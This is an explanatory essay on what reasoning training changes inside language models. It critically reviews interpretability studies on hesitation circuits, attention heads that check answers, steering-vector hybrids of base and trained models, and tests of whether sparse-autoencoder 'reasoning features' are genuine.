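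The hybrid result shows that the changes outside the MLPs aren't sufficient for the trained behaviour, but it probably understates their importance. The hybrid's attention and MLPs had never trained together, and 31.6% of its replies broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the distilled model's. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy, and retraining its normalisation weights barely helped. The same table of token choices shows that the trained attention and embeddings removed 10.7 points of disagreement by themselves. The hybrid's score therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from attention and how much from the MLPs.

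### What the features respond to

Hu and colleagues classified features from the adapter that had an average of 1.4 active features per layer. For each of 7,000 features, they gave a language model up to ten passages on which the feature was most active and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The language model classified about 48% of the features as general language, such as punctuation and common words, in addition to the 37% technical content and 8.6% reasoning behaviour mentioned earlier. Most of the rest had no clear pattern. When the same language model classified individual neurons from the base and distilled models, it labelled about 3% in each as reasoning, so the adapter does seem to concentrate on what reasoning training changed.

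With 7,000 features, sampling error could shift these percentages by only about a point, so the category definitions are a bigger problem. The instructions put "therefore" and "hence" under general language and "let x be" under mathematics, and reserved the reasoning category for hesitation, self-correction, checking and thinking aloud. A feature that made a deduction more reliable would probably have been put in one of the other two categories. The passages were about 71% mathematics, 21% code and 8% science, so a large share of technical features was likely regardless of what training had changed.

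The passages that activate a feature most strongly may also be a poor guide to what it usually does. In a separate test, a language model tried to recognise a feature's activating passages from a written description. It was right 82% to 84% of the time for the strongest activations but only 69% to 73% for activations drawn evenly from the whole range, where guessing would give 50%. The census also counts a feature active once in a million tokens the same as one active in every sentence. It is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training mainly adds knowledge, and Hu and colleagues partly concede this by calling the census a rough proxy.

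### Why the model writes "Wait" after a correct answer

An attribution graph traces one predicted token back to its causes. Each connection shows the estimated contribution of one node to another. In Hu and colleagues' graphs, the nodes are the adapter's features, the embeddings of the tokens so far and the predicted token. The base model's MLPs have no nodes, and the method traces contributions back through them, so the graph shows what training added and how the additions connect.

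The main example comes from AIME 2025. The problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the model with the adapter correctly wrote that the sum was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

The largest contributions came from features whose directions raise the probability of words like "Wait". These hesitation features depended on very few other adapter features. Some of their input came from "template" features, which are active only on the formatting around the user's question, and the rest came straight from token embeddings through the base model. This agrees with other evidence that base models already have directions for backtracking. Earlier hesitation words in the reply also contributed directly to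 the new "Wait", much as an induction circuit would continue a pattern.

The proposed answer, "70", made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature in the graph checked the answer or represented uncertainty about it. The graph therefore gives no evidence that uncertainty about 70 caused the pause. Hu and colleagues found similar graphs when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a prompt contained a typo.

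A check could still be missing from the graph if the base model did it using tokens other than the final answer. The graph would show such a check only as credit flowing back to those tokens, with no feature to identify it. Attention is another weak point. *RelP* (2025), a paper on the kind of relevance propagation used here, reports smaller improvements over an older method for attention outputs than for MLP outputs.

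If the template features help trigger hesitation, the model should hesitate as readily on legal questions as on mathematical ones, because the formatting around the question is the same. This prediction about transfer is testable, but it concerns only style, and accuracy could stay the same.

### Removing and restoring hesitation

To test the circuit, Hu and colleagues selected all 4,812 hesitation features, meaning those with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most. They added 811 template features, bringing the total to about 2.5% of the adapter.

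With the full adapter, the model wrote "wait" 5.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Removing the hesitation features cut this to 1.5, and also removing the template features cut it to 0.5. The average reply shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. The fall in "wait" is unsurprising, since the selection rule picked features that promote such words. Adding features to the hybrid, which almost never wrote "wait", is a better test. Template features alone raised the rate to 0.2 and hesitation features alone to 1.5, but both together raised it to 8.2. That is nearly five times the sum of the separate effects, so the two groups interact. Even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

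Removing both groups reduced accuracy on only one of the four benchmarks, AIME25, where it fell from 26% to 20%. Each score comes from ten attempts at each of 30 problems, so the drop is about 18 correct answers out of 300. It could be due to chance, but it could also mean that hesitation is mostly habit on easier questions and still useful on the hardest ones.

Subtracting half of each selected feature's contribution in the distilled model itself also shortened replies, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Subtracting the full contribution made the text incoherent.

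### What changes in attention

The adapter leaves the trained attention in place, so anything that training changed there remains unexplained. Shao and Wu (2025) argue in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* that the most important change is in the output projection, the matrix that combines the results of a layer's attention heads and writes them to the residual stream. They copied one kind of matrix at a time from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into its base model. With the new output projections, the base model solved 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems instead of 2, close to the distilled model's 7. Copying the MLPs instead made it write nonsense and solve none.

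But at 7 billion parameters, copying the output projections made replies longer without a notable gain in accuracy. This agrees with the results from Hu and colleagues' hybrid, which contains those projections and every other trained weight outside the MLPs. Shao and Wu also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 written solutions. Changing the output projections, embeddings, normalisation weights and final matrix matched full training on AIME 2024 at 36.7%, but reached 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 59.1% for full training and 48.5% before training.

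These results seem to conflict with those of Ward and colleagues, who added adapters throughout the same 32-billion-parameter model and found that the MLP adapters mattered most. Both findings could be right if training can produce similar behaviour in whichever weights are trainable. To find where a particular model's new behaviour is, researchers have to test that model's own components.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that became important during training. They built a circuit for each version of a model by scoring every connection and keeping the strongest ones, and called a head "emergent" if it appeared only in the trained model's circuit. Many heads emerged during SFT, and most of them stayed. During RL, a smaller set came and went as the reward fluctuated. The counts include any head that moved from just below the cut-off to just above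 it, so some "emergent" heads may have changed very little. The circuits also come from comparing the opening words of replies, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" in the reasoning model and "To determine" in the base model, so they may partly reflect style.

The ablation results are mixed. Park and colleagues disabled about five to ten heads at a time in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models.

| Model and change | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
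|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, intact | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, without emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, without heads found only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, intact | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, without emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, without heads found only in the base circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Removing emergent heads raised three of the four scores in the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, which contradicts the paper's claim that removing them consistently harms performance. On AIME 2024, that model solved four more problems without them. In the smaller model, removing the other group of heads lowered GPQA and AMC scores more than removing the emergent heads did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that emergent heads have a special role in reasoning.

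A better search would exclude heads that matter for all kinds of text. *CircuitLens* (2026) does this by removing each head and comparing the damage on reasoning tasks with the damage on general language. It finds 46 "reasoning-sensitive" heads out of 784 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but does not claim to have verified how they affect the answer.

Studies of attention heads also suggest that reasoning training changes what models attend to. *Thought Anchors* (2025) examined the heads that focus most sharply on particular sentences, and found that they gave the most important sentences 1.8 times as much attention in a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as in its base model. The difference did not appear in a distilled Llama model. In models that take images, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that RL increased attention from the written reasoning to the image in middle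 and late layers, across several training recipes. These increases don't prove that the extra attention improves the answers.

### Heads that check an answer or set the mode

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun et al., 2025) describes a form of self-checking that could be hard to see in the MLPs alone. Lee, Sun and colleagues used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After each attempt, the model writes either "this works" or "not" followed by the target, which makes it easy to find where it judges an answer.

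When the model reached a correct answer, 33 of its 576 attention heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Disabling these heads almost always made the model reject correct answers and keep searching, and disabling just three of them had nearly the same effect. When Lee and colleagues switched off a small set of MLP directions associated with words like "success", the model became less certain but still accepted correct answers. Disabling the three heads also made those MLP directions much less active, so the heads apparently trigger them.

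The base model used similar components when its prompt included five worked examples. Disabling the 33 heads again disrupted nearly all of its checks, at least temporarily, but disabling only the three did so less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that RL strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. Consistent with this, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that in arithmetic, RL changes which outputs are likely but leaves the model's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

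In DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model, disrupting checking to the same degree took 351 heads, and the model usually detected its mistake soon afterwards. A general reasoning model therefore seems to have several ways to check an answer. Countdown is also unusually easy because the prompt contains the number that the answer has to match. Neither the AIME problem about number bases nor a legal argument has such a target, so heads that compare an answer with the prompt may be of little use there.

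Attention can also carry the signal that controls whether a model reasons at length. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies models that give short, direct answers when the prompt contains an empty reasoning section. Only five to seven heads in each model gave at least a tenth of their attention to that section. Blocking this attention moved the original model towards its long-reasoning mode. Exchanging single heads' outputs between the models before and after RL showed that the heads with the largest effects also attended strongly to the empty section.

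RL had therefore worked partly by changing how the model responded to a switch it already had. The template features in Hu and colleagues' adapter suggest that something similar happened in a distilled model, since they also respond to formatting. Such a change could affect every subject at once, but it would improve accuracy only where the base model's longer reasoning was any good.

### From one token to the final answer

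An attribution graph explains a single token, but an investigator of transfer wants to know why the final answer was right. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose integrated policy gradient (IPG), which applies the scoring rule of RL to a model's activations and leaves its weights alone. Each of the model's attempts at a problem gets an advantage A, as in RL. In simplified notation, the score of component i is

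score_i = Σ_t a_t,i × ∫₀¹ E[A × ∂ log p_t / ∂a_t,i] dα

Here a_t,i is the component's activation at token t, and p_t is the probability of the token the model wrote. The derivative measures how much a slightly stronger activation would raise that probability. The integral averages this effect as the activations grow from zero (α = 0) to their actual values (α = 1), because a derivative at a single point can be misleading.

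In the earlier example, 4 of 16 attempts at the divisor problem were correct, with advantages of +1.73 for correct attempts and −0.58 for wrong ones. If a component has an activation of 2, and strengthening it raises the total log-probability of every attempt at a rate of 0.3, the positive and negative advantages cancel and its score is zero. If the rate is 0.3 for correct attempts but only 0.1 for wrong ones, the score is 2 × (4 × 1.73 × 0.3 − 12 × 0.58 × 0.1) / 16, or about 0.17. A component that makes the model write more without making it more accurate should therefore score low.

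Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Removing the highest-scoring features cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random ones cut it only to 59.8%. Removing the highest-scoring features also lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 12.1 to 10.8. That score had little room to fall, but the proportional loss was also smaller, about a tenth compared with more than half on MATH-500.

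They also compared IPG's choices with a more direct test that removed groups of neurons (here, single entries of the residual stream) and measured the effect. Only about 30% of IPG's top neurons were also in the direct test's top group, but this was well above the 6% for a random choice and the at most 9% for three other attribution methods.

The experiment most relevant to transfer amplified neurons that IPG had selected on mathematics and then tested the model on programming. Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, rose from 11.6% to 21.3%, compared with 15.2% for the best competing method. This suggests that the two domains share useful components, although better formatting could also explain a gain from such a low starting score. Amplifying neurons selected on programming raised accuracy on common-sense questions only from 21.1% to 22.7%, and both scores are close to the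 20% expected from guessing among five answers.

Li and colleagues also took the neurons that IPG had selected in the instruction-tuned Qwen model and amplified them in DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.0% on AIME 2024 and from 13.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. They conclude that distillation preserves and strengthens mechanisms from the base model. But Park and colleagues found that the same distilled model scored 30.0% and 26.6% on these tests without amplification. They sampled each token from the model's predicted probabilities, whereas Li and colleagues always took the most likely token. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from correcting a problem caused by always taking the most likely token.

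IPG scores the components of one model and doesn't show what training changed. But Li and colleagues point out that it can score any interpretable component, so an investigator could apply it to the features of a transcoder adapter. This would estimate how much each new computation contributes to correct answers, whereas the census only counts features. The investigator could run IPG separately on mathematics and law to see whether the same features matter in both, then remove the shared features to test the estimate.

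## Rebuilding the trained model from parts of the base model

Removing a component can show that the trained model depends on it, but not whether the base model already had it. Venhoff and colleagues investigated that question by trying to make the base model perform like the trained one. If training only taught the model when to use skills it already had, a base model that gets the right push at the right moment should score about as well as the trained one. If it still scores badly, either the base model lacks something or the pushes were poor. The work was partly motivated by an earlier finding about backtracking.

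### A backtracking signal the base model doesn't act on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They had it answer 300 questions and used a language model to mark the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. They then ran both the base and distilled models on this text and recorded the layer 10 activations shortly before each backtrack. Subtracting the average activation over the rest of the reasoning from the average before backtracks gives a steering vector. For example, if the average were (2, 3) before a backtrack and (2, 1) elsewhere, the vector would be (0, 2).

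The vectors worked best when they came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, and the effect was about as large as with a vector from the distilled model's own activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so both models seem to represent similar things at that point in the text. Yet neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that fine-tuning put a signal already present in the base model to a new use.

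It is unclear what the signal represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait". It is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and inactive in some where it does. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less than the vector did, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model. Counting hesitation words is also only a rough measure of backtracking. A language model classified 63% of the sentences containing them as backtracking when no steering was applied, and only 48% under the strongest steering.

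If the signal is general, the new response could transfer to other subjects. For example, if the base model produces the same signal while reading a doubtful legal argument, the signal would trigger the new response there too, even if all the training had been in mathematics.

### Building the hybrid

Venhoff and colleagues call their method constructive model diffing. To list the things a reasoning model does, they first had the trained models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained small SAEs on these averages, with 5 to 50 features instead of the usual thousands, and let at most three be active for any sentence. Having so few features forced the SAEs to group sentences into broad categories, which a language model then named from examples. For the smallest model, the categories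 included defining symbols, manipulating algebra, declaring an answer and stating legal findings.

Retraining one of these SAEs from different random starting points gave mostly the same categories, which is not true of large SAEs. The names a language model gave the categories are less certain. When a person labelled 15 categories without seeing those names, 8 labels matched and 6 matched partly. The person tended to describe subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while the language model described operations, such as applying known formulas. This difference matters for predicting transfer, because applying a formula is useful in many more fields than knowing the properties of copper.

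Venhoff and colleagues then trained a category vector for each category, using typical sentences from the trained model and the text leading up to each one. They added the vector to the frozen base model's activations and adjusted it until the base model gave the trained model's sentence a high probability and its own usual continuation a low one. They also trained a general "bias" vector on random samples of the trained model's reasoning to capture habits found throughout it, such as writing in the first person.

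Ward and colleagues made their vector by averaging activations, but training a vector for its effect can work much better. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the gains from RL in image generators by adding constant vectors to the original generator. For a generator trained to draw legible text, the average change in activations recovered 21.5% of the gain, while vectors fitted to the trained generator's output recovered 94.4%. A better vector might therefore make the base Llama model backtrack after all.

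The hybrid model then uses the base model to write an answer one token at a time, while the trained model processes the same text. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid leaves the base model's activations unchanged. When their predictions differ, the SAE identifies the category that best fits the trained model's current activation, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. Another small network sets the strength of the added vector.

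On the earlier question about the divisors of 360, the base model might write 2³ × 3² × 5 and be about to guess an answer, while the trained model would first write what to do with the exponents. Because the models differ here, the hybrid adds the vector for planning the next step. The base model still has to supply the plan. If it never learned to add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results, adding the vector will probably produce a confident but wrong plan.

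### Nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of base and trained models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four of the trained models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a family trained by RL alone. Another four are DeepSeek's distilled models, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The last two columns of the table show how many of the hybrid's tokens received a category vector on MATH500, which category it used most, and that category's share of the steering.

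| Base model | Trained model | Training | Tokens steered | Most-used category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | RL | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 12.0% | Prompting itself (23%) |
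| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 12.9% | Restating the problem (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 22.7% | Arithmetic (27%) |

On MATH500, ORZ-7B's base model solved 63.9% of the problems, the hybrid 75.7% and the trained model 87.6%, so

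gap recovered = (75.7 − 63.9) / (87.6 − 63.9) = 11.8 / 23.7 ≈ 50%

Out of 500 problems, steering gained 59 and RL gained about 118.

That is well below the 76% that Venhoff and colleagues report as the average for RL-trained models. The small models and the easier GSM8K problems raise that average. On the two harder sets, MATH500 and Hendrycks-MATH, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RL pairs.

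The 11% average for distilled models includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%. An earlier abstract of the paper counted QwQ-32B among the RL-trained models, and returning it to that group would lower the RL average to about 65%. The difference between the two kinds of training is large under either grouping.

Averages of this score can be misleading when some of the gaps are small. In an earlier version of the paper, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K and its distilled version scored 94.8%. The hybrid scored 94.4%, which recovers 82% of that 2.2-point gap, but a score one point lower would have recovered 36%. The smallest distilled model scored below its base model on GSM8K, so there was no gap to recover.

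The table also shows that the RL hybrids used their vectors mostly to start calculations and work in steps, which are more ordinary behaviors than the backtracking and self-reflection at the center of the debate. In the smallest pair, another 28% of the steering on MATH500 went to declaring an answer, so part of that model's gain may come from finishing a solution and stating the result.

### What the controls show

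In the earlier version, Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts of the hybrid mattered, using Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500. All the steered versions below include the general bias vector.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Random category at each token | 77.8% |
| Random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
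| QwQ-32B | 86.4% |

Choosing the right category with the right vector added 6.6 points over the best control, or 33 problems out of 500. That is probably more than chance, and it supports the claim that the specific directions matter. But 13.4 points of the hybrid's 21-point gain came from the bias vector alone, which involves no selection among behaviours. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore did not depend on picking the right operation at the right time.

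Choosing the category at random changes which behaviour the vector induces, but not the positions where the hybrid steers. Testing the timing requires a control that steers at random positions, which the final version of the paper includes.

Work with constant vectors raises further doubts about whether training teaches timing. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of four language models and used RL to train one vector per layer, which they added at every token. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as with full RL training. A constant vector carries no information about when to do anything, so if it is enough, the base model's own layers must already determine most of the timing once something pushes them into the right general state. Meral and colleagues reached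 a similar view of image generators, where the vectors are the same for every prompt and the frozen generator handles whatever is specific to each one.

But some of these gains are smaller than they look. In the test by Sinii and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 28.7% on 500 MATH problems, and their vectors raised its score to 65.3%. Venhoff and colleagues prompted the same base model to reason step by step and measured 66.2% on MATH500 without steering. The two groups used different prompts and marking, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the vectors may mostly have made this model reason in the expected form and put its answer in a box.

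### The trained model is still in the loop

The hybrid still relies on the trained model at every token. The trained model processes what the base model has written, and its activations determine which vector the hybrid adds. Suppose the base model makes an arithmetic mistake. The trained model may detect it and trigger the category for checking, and the base model then finds the mistake. The base model did the check, but detecting that one was needed may have been the harder part. Venhoff and colleagues call these decisions the model's "heuristics" and say RL teaches them. But the word "when" makes it easy to overlook that deciding when to check can take as much mathematical skill as the check itself.

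In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions. RL had left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. When the base model generated answers with a small fraction of tokens taken from the RL-trained model, accuracy rose to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base level. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also recovered RL-level accuracy by replacing tokens. The fewest replacements were needed when tokens were selected by how much RL had changed their log-probability.

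These results fit the idea that RL mostly redirects a model at a few decisive points. They also show how a hybrid could succeed for the wrong reason, since it intervenes only where the two models disagree, and most of the trained model's advantage comes from its choices there. The trained model had even more influence in the earlier version, which tried several steering strengths at each disagreement and kept the token to which the trained model gave the highest probability.

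Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to determine the right words for hundreds of different problems. But the sequence in which the fixed vectors are chosen can vary between problems, so it can carry information too. With QwQ-32B, the earlier hybrid steered about 98 tokens per MATH500 problem. A choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits, so 98 choices could carry about 380 bits, and an answer below 1,000 needs only 10. Nothing suggests that the hybrid encodes answers in these choices, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule it out.

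The experiment by Sinii and colleagues avoids the problem, because it uses no trained model once the vectors are in place. On MATH, their vectors raised the instruction-tuned Llama model's score from 32.5% to 50.8%, compared with 52.4% for full RL training. This closes 92% of the gap, although format may account for some of the gain. The result is good evidence that RL on these problems needs very little new machinery. It is weaker evidence about timing than Venhoff and colleagues' result seems to be.

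All of these experiments interpret steering vectors as amplifiers of existing computations. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) notes that this view is widely held, and Sinii and colleagues call it a working assumption. It is reasonable for a single vector, which is too small to encode a procedure with several steps. But a vector can also trigger a computation that the base model never performs on ordinary text, even though the weights for it are already there. For example, if a neuron needs an input of 3 to become active and never gets more than 1 in ordinary text, a vector that adds 4 will activate it.

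### Missing mechanisms or weak vectors?

Venhoff and colleagues base their claim that distillation installs new mechanisms on two findings that they describe as independent, but the findings are related. The hybrids for distilled models recovered little of the accuracy gap, and the category vectors for those models finished training with a much higher loss than the vectors for purely RL-trained models. The hybrids use these vectors, so if the vectors are poor for any reason, the hybrids will be poor too. The second finding therefore partly explains the first and can't confirm it separately.

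The vectors could be poor for reasons other than missing skills. They are trained to make the base model reproduce the trained model's sentences word for word. A distilled model writes in its teacher's style, to which the base model assigns low probability from the first word, while an RL-trained model writes much more like its base. The loss would therefore be higher for the distilled model even if both models' sentences performed the same operation. In the hybrid for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, 82% of the steering went to restating the problem, which seems unlikely to close a gap in accuracy.

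Another reason for caution is that the earlier version of the paper reported much higher recovery for some of the same pairs. On MATH500, the hybrids for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models closed 58% and 57% of the gap, and the one for QwQ-32B closed 91%. In the final version, the averages with and without QwQ-32B imply that its recovery was only about 20%. The earlier method let the trained model select among candidate tokens, and removing that help may account for much of the fall, though other details also changed. Because recovery depends so heavily on the method, we can't yet use it to determine whether a mechanism is absent or the vectors failed to reach it.

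The two groups of models also differ in their base models and training data, as well as in the type of training. The RL-trained models all started from general Qwen models, while the distilled group includes a Llama model and a mathematics specialist. The cleanest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where a distilled model, an RL-trained model and QwQ-32B all started from the same base model.

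A better-controlled experiment would fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions written by ORZ-7B, then build a hybrid for the fine-tuned model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that imitating an RL-trained network caused about as little forgetting as RL. If the new hybrid recovered close to the 50% recovered for ORZ-7B, the low figures for distillation would reflect how much the teacher's writing differs from the student's. If recovery stayed near 10%, learning by imitation would be the likelier cause.

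All three test sets are mathematics, so the 76% isn't evidence that better timing would help in law or medicine. The method could be extended to those subjects fairly easily, because the categories already come from questions on many subjects and a hybrid could answer held-out legal questions from the same exam. If RL on maths had improved the legal score, the share of that gain the hybrid recovered would show how much of the transfer came from skills the base model already had.

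### Old signals, new responses

Findings on hesitation seem to conflict with the claim that distillation installs new mechanisms. Ward and colleagues' distilled model backtracked in response to a signal from its base model, and the hesitation circuit that Hu and colleagues traced drew mainly on representations the base model already had. If even this conspicuous habit of distilled models relies on what the base model already had, it is unclear which new mechanisms distillation installed.

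Much of the conflict is over what counts as a "mechanism". A behaviour such as backtracking needs a signal that it is called for and a response to that signal. In the Llama pair, the base model had the signal but did not respond to it, while the distilled model did. Venhoff and colleagues count a mechanism as present only if a vector can make the base model carry out the behaviour, so by their test backtracking would count as new. Ward and colleagues describe the same change as repurposing something the base model already had. Both accounts fit a distilled model that has learned a new response to an existing signal.

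The findings also concern different outcomes. Ward and colleagues counted hesitation words, while the gap recovered is based on correct answers. Hu and colleagues removed most of a distilled model's hesitation with little loss of accuracy, so hesitation could depend entirely on the base model's representations while most of the gain in accuracy came from something new, perhaps more reliable calculation or better knowledge of formulas.

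The Llama pair would be a good place to test this reconciliation, because both groups have studied it. An investigator could train a vector for backtracking in the base model and check whether the model then returns to a doubtful step and corrects it, rather than just writing "wait". If it did, that would mean the base model already had a response and Ward and colleagues' averaged vector was too crude to trigger it. If no vector worked, the investigator could train a transcoder adapter for the pair and add only its hesitation features to the base model. If the model then backtracked, those features would be the missing response. Adding only the calculation features and measuring accuracy would show whether distillation had also added something that helps the model get answers right.

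## Checking that a "reasoning feature" is about reasoning

Adding only a distilled model's calculation features to its base model would be a good test of what training installed, provided those features are in fact for calculation. Features are easy to mislabel because reasoning text contains many marker words, such as "wait", "first", "so" and "therefore". A feature that is much more active on reasoning than on other text may only be detecting one of these words.

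A wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction about transfer. Suppose a feature in a maths-trained model detects only the word "wait", but an investigator labels it "checks a step". If the feature is later active while the model answers legal questions, the investigator may conclude that a checking skill carried over to law. In fact, the model has only started writing "wait" in its legal answers, which may be no better than before.

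### Choosing candidates

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how well such labels hold up. They studied SAE features in six open models, including DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
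- It stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

Many earlier studies relied on the first criterion alone, and Ma and colleagues used it to choose their candidates. Their reasoning text came from solutions to hard mathematics problems or from worked answers to general questions, and their other text came from a large general collection. For each passage they took the feature's highest activation at any token, and then calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

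d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 4, d is (6 − 2) / 4 = 1. The 100 features with the highest d were kept for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

This procedure may favour marker words too much. It scores each passage only by its highest activation, so one strong response to "wait" gives the whole passage a high score. Ma and colleagues also truncated each text to 64 tokens, and the opening of a long solution is more likely to set up the problem than to correct a mistake.

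In the Gemma 3 models, the 100 features chosen using mathematics questions and the 100 chosen using general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. The models may reason differently about the two kinds of question, but the two datasets also differ in writing style, which could explain the small overlap.

### Inserting a few words

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate was most active, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, again using Cohen's d, and kept the strongest result from eight insertion methods. They counted a d of 0.2 or more as at least a small effect and 0.8 or more as a large one. The table gives the percentage of candidates affected. The Gemma 3 ranges cover three layers in each model.

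| Model | Mathematics: large effect | Mathematics: any effect | General questions: large effect | General questions: any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54 | 45–79 | 29–47 | 56–83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58–66 | 89–90 | 39–47 | 72–79 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46 | 77 | 25 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 83 | 26 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 46 | 6 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 56 | 1 | 43 |

The paper reports, as its main finding, that inserting a few tokens activates 45% to 90% of candidate features across 22 configurations. That range covers only the 14 configurations in the first three rows of the table. Including the other eight, which come from the last three rows and two repeats with different ranking rules, widens the range to 43%–96%.

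These percentages include small effects. If activations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means a passage with the inserted words scores higher than one without them only 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a d of 0.8. Across the 14 main configurations, an average of 74% of candidates showed some effect and 44% showed a large one. Large effects were rare in the Gemma 2 models, so an investigator can't assume the rate in one model applies to another.

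The size of the effect also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted words closed 94% of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the words closed only 36%. A few very large activations probably account for the higher percentage.

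The comparison passages had nothing inserted, so the test doesn't separate the effect of these particular tokens from the effect of inserting any tokens. This matters because, in the same layer, putting the tokens at the start of the passage was the most effective method for 70% of features. Inserting random tokens in the same place would be an easy control.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

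Candidates that hardly responded to inserted words could still respond to a sentence pattern or style. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the passages and tokens that activated each one most strongly. Gemini proposed what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fitted the proposed pattern, which counted if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning, which counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. The process stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict on each feature.

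It judged none of the 248 features from the main configurations to be genuine reasoning features, and it was highly confident that 236 of them detected something else. The result was the same for another 126 features from the other eight configurations.

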